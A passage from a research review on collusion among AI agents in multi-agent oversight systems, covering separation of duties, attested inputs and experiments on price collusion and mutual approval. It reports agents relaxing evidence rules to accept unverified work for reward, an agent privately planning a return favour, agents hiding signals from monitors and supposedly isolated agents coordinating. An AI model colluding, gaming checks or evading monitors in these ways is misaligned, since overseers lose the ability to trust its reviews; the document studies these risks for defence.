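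AuthorityLens measures the middle column, which doesn't change when the auditor stops reading the report. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a separate participant, whether or not it is independent or diligent.

Chen and colleagues applied the measure to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the workspace. In Codex, switching to the Full Access setting only raised the number of possible outcomes from 597 to 599, but 279 outcomes that had required both the main agent and a reviewer now required only the main agent. Helper agents that Codex starts have the same powers as the main agent, so starting ten helpers would add ten agents able to act alone. In Gemini CLI, adding a model as reviewer raised the average number of required participants from 1.857 to 2.837 in the default mode. These participant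 counts are upper limits, because any route they missed could only lower the number required.

### Facts from someone other than the proposer

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, tries to fix the weakness in the last row of the table. The book proposes AAM/5C, a design for large organisations' computer systems. One layer proposes an action, another decides on it by applying signed policies in ordinary code, and a third issues a permit for that one action. Goujon argues that this separation makes collusion difficult as long as the facts behind each decision are attested, meaning that a component other than the agent being checked produced or signed them.

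An agent's statements about itself may only make a decision stricter. In the book's example, an agent asks to discount a product and reports a score for how well its plan matches the organisation's goals. A low or missing score reduces the maximum discount the agent may give, but a high score never raises that maximum.

An agent that falsifies its own input is acting alone, so this is not strictly collusion. Attestation forces that agent to find an accomplice, which moves the example from the last row of the table back to the second, but it cannot stop the accomplice from helping. Goujon also accepts that a single compromised component can be enough if it governs the policies or attests the facts. An attested input therefore helps only if its source is harder to corrupt than the proposer.

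Separation can still be useful without attestation, though it no longer guarantees anything. An auditor that works from a proposer's summary may notice that the summary contradicts itself. Attested facts can also mislead if the proposer chooses which documents the auditor reads. It could send the genuine council report and leave out the police table. The Tribunal avoids this by giving its Auditor the whole packet of passages.

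Goujon calls the argument heuristic and leaves a formal proof to later work. The book has not been peer-reviewed and reports no experiments. Its suggestion to treat a refusal rate of zero as a warning sign would be easy to adopt in a role system. An auditor that has never rejected a finding may have stopped checking, though it may also be working with excellent advocates.

### Approving one's own request through another agent

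Jing quotes an objection from the company Kovrr that separation of duties works among people because "a human cannot approve their own request", whereas agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

An auditor that is not allowed to submit findings could still publish its own by sending the text to the proposer, which submits it for the auditor to approve. The log would show a submission by one agent and an approval by another, as the rules require. If the proposer forwards whatever it receives, the auditor has in effect acted alone, but if the proposer first checks the text against the sources, the auditor can publish the finding only if the proposer cooperates or makes a mistake.

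The objection therefore defeats a rule that compares only the names on the submission and the approval. It is weaker against a system that blocks messages from the auditor to the proposer, or that records whose message prompted a submission. Jing did not test either defence.

Blocking messages between agents is also difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages and coordinate. Agents can collude through permitted messages too. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that hide a signal in a message that follows the protocol and looks harmless to a monitor, so that their later agreement looks like two independent judgements.

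### Collusion in simulated markets

Much of the experimental work on collusion concerns prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents sold competing products over many rounds, with each round's profit counting 95% as much as the previous round's. The competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.92. The agents' prices converged in all ten runs, after 195 rounds on average. They settled at an average of $1.80, nearly three-quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

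In one run, the first agent opened at $5.00 and then moved between $2.00 and $2.50, while the second stayed between $1.80 and $2.00. Their prices began to converge at about round 76, and both settled near $1.79. The agents often mentioned stability and avoiding price wars in their written reasoning, although such text does not reliably show how a model reached its decision.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, reviews other results from markets. Keppo and colleagues found that language models of different sizes still colluded with each other, but that collusion broke down when a language model was paired with a simpler learning algorithm. They also found that adding sellers reduced collusion, though not steadily. In simulated auctions, monitoring combined with restrictions on messages reduced coordination. In another market, a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only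 in the prompt but worked when the system enforced it. Cahyono also cites evidence that, when models cannot communicate, those from the same family converge on the same choice more often than other models do. Sharing a model may therefore make tacit coordination easier, as well as causing shared errors.

### Mutual approval in a joint task

Cahyono's own experiment comes closer to auditing. It uses a game by Shi and colleagues in which two agents, Alice and Bob, each check whether a computer program has a bug and then judge each other's work. They may accept it only after receiving the other's complete log. But the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject the other's work.

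Agents earn 10 points for each verdict that correctly reflects whether the other agent did its task properly. Because the other agent usually did, the reward favours acceptance. After each round, the agents learn whether they earned the reward and write private notes for later rounds. Shi and colleagues found that both agents accepted in at least one round in 94% of sequences across ten models. Some pairs agreed in their messages to accept, and in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

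Cahyono tested what ends mutual acceptance once it has formed. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at their second mutual acceptance, then resumed each history several times with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
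| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not accept each other's work, but once pairs had been rewarded, removing the reward did little to stop them. After the reward stopped without notice, the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs kept accepting in every round, whether or not they had begun with an explicit agreement. GPT-6-Luna's pairs never made such an agreement. Deleting only part of the agents' memory stopped mutual acceptance in only one of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

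When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent and made Bob's work faulty, Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. The game also rewarded rejecting faulty work, so the rule and the reward no longer conflicted. The result suggests that these agents could still check work, but not that they would follow a rule that loses them points.

Replacing one of the two agents tests whether the behaviour depended on the partner. With the reward stopped, the new agents never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agents still did. DeepSeek agents accepted it in 99% of their verdicts, GPT-6-Luna agents in 73% (compared with 88% beside their old partners) and Gemini agents in 56% (compared with 100%). Gemini's acceptances therefore depended a good deal on the partner, while DeepSeek's hardly did.

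"Collusion" may be the wrong word for some of what Cahyono measured. An agent in this game can earn points by accepting sound work whatever its partner does, so two agents can break the rule without coordinating. Cahyono's own explanation is that the remaining agent has learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, which requires no bargain with its partner. This matters to operators because replacing one agent leaves the other's habit in place. While the reward continued, the habit spread to the newcomer, and mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of the 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

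*PROVE* (2026), which trained agents in a similar game using verified evidence, reports a clearer case of a return favour. Only one round of its post-training evaluation was collusive. One agent had rejected its partner's work for seven rounds and had been told nearly every time that the rejection was wrong. It then wrote in its private notes that it would "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", and did so in the next round. One round later, both agents were rejecting each other's work again.

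Cahyono is the sole author, and 15 histories per model is a small sample. Two pilot studies in markets also failed because new agents did not compete by default, so there was no way to tell lasting collusion from mere repetition.

### How closely these settings resemble a role system

Alice, like an auditor who relies on an advocate's summary, must judge another agent's work and has a rule about what counts as evidence. The experiment suggests that such an auditor may come to treat the summary as sufficient when under pressure to accept, and that giving it the full record is a better remedy than a fine.

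The differences between the game and role systems mostly favour role systems. Alice and Bob can approve each other, while an advocate cannot approve anything. The game rewards acceptance and keeps every round in memory, whereas PROCTOR's Teacher starts each round afresh. The game's rule also made it impossible to accept even good work, while the Tribunal's Auditor can read every passage it needs. The game also has no critic to watch Alice and Bob.

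Designers can remove these advantages without noticing. Measuring an auditor by how many cases reach a verdict rewards acceptance. Letting the agents keep their conversation across cases to save time gives them the memory that sustained mutual approval in Cahyono's experiment.

The market experiments are less like a system of advocates, critics and judges, since sellers do not judge evidence and nobody tells them to oppose each other. But they show that agents can coordinate by watching each other over many rounds. Simulated peer review is more similar because reviewers judge submissions much as critics do, though reviewers also compete for access.

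### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an advocate, a critic and an auditor collude when code enforces their limits. Researchers could build one largely from existing parts. Each case would contain a claim with a known answer, a set of passages, and a true or false finding prepared by the researchers. Without the true findings, an auditor that rejected everything would seem to resist collusion.

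The researchers would replace the advocate with a script, so that they control its behaviour, and let it rate the auditor after every case. In one condition the script gives high ratings only when the auditor has accepted its finding. In another it gives as many high ratings, but at random. A third uses a fresh auditor with no history and no ratings. If *a*F, *a*R and *a*0 are the shares of false findings that the auditor accepts under favours, under random ratings and when fresh, then

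*a*F − *a*R

measures its response to the favours, while *a*0 measures its ordinary mistakes, including any it shares with the model that wrote the findings. If the three shares were 30%, 12% and 10%, favours would account for 18 points. Telling an acceptance rate of 20% from one of 10% would take about 200 separate false findings in each condition, and repeated runs on the same finding would not count as separate.

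If the auditor responded to scripted favours, that would show only that it can be drawn into a bargain. The next stage would put models in all three roles to test whether an advocate offers such favours unprompted, and whether a critic stops objecting to flaws it reports when working alone. The researchers should score actions as well as messages, since agents can collude tacitly, without messages that reveal it. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion in cooperative tasks, has a model rate the agents' messages from 0 to 5 and measures their actions separately, so that the two can be compared.

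Each stage should be tested first with the limits written only in the prompts, and then with code enforcing them. Memory, private messages and a shared reward for reaching a verdict should be changed one at a time, because changing them all at once would make it impossible to tell which change had prevented the collusion.
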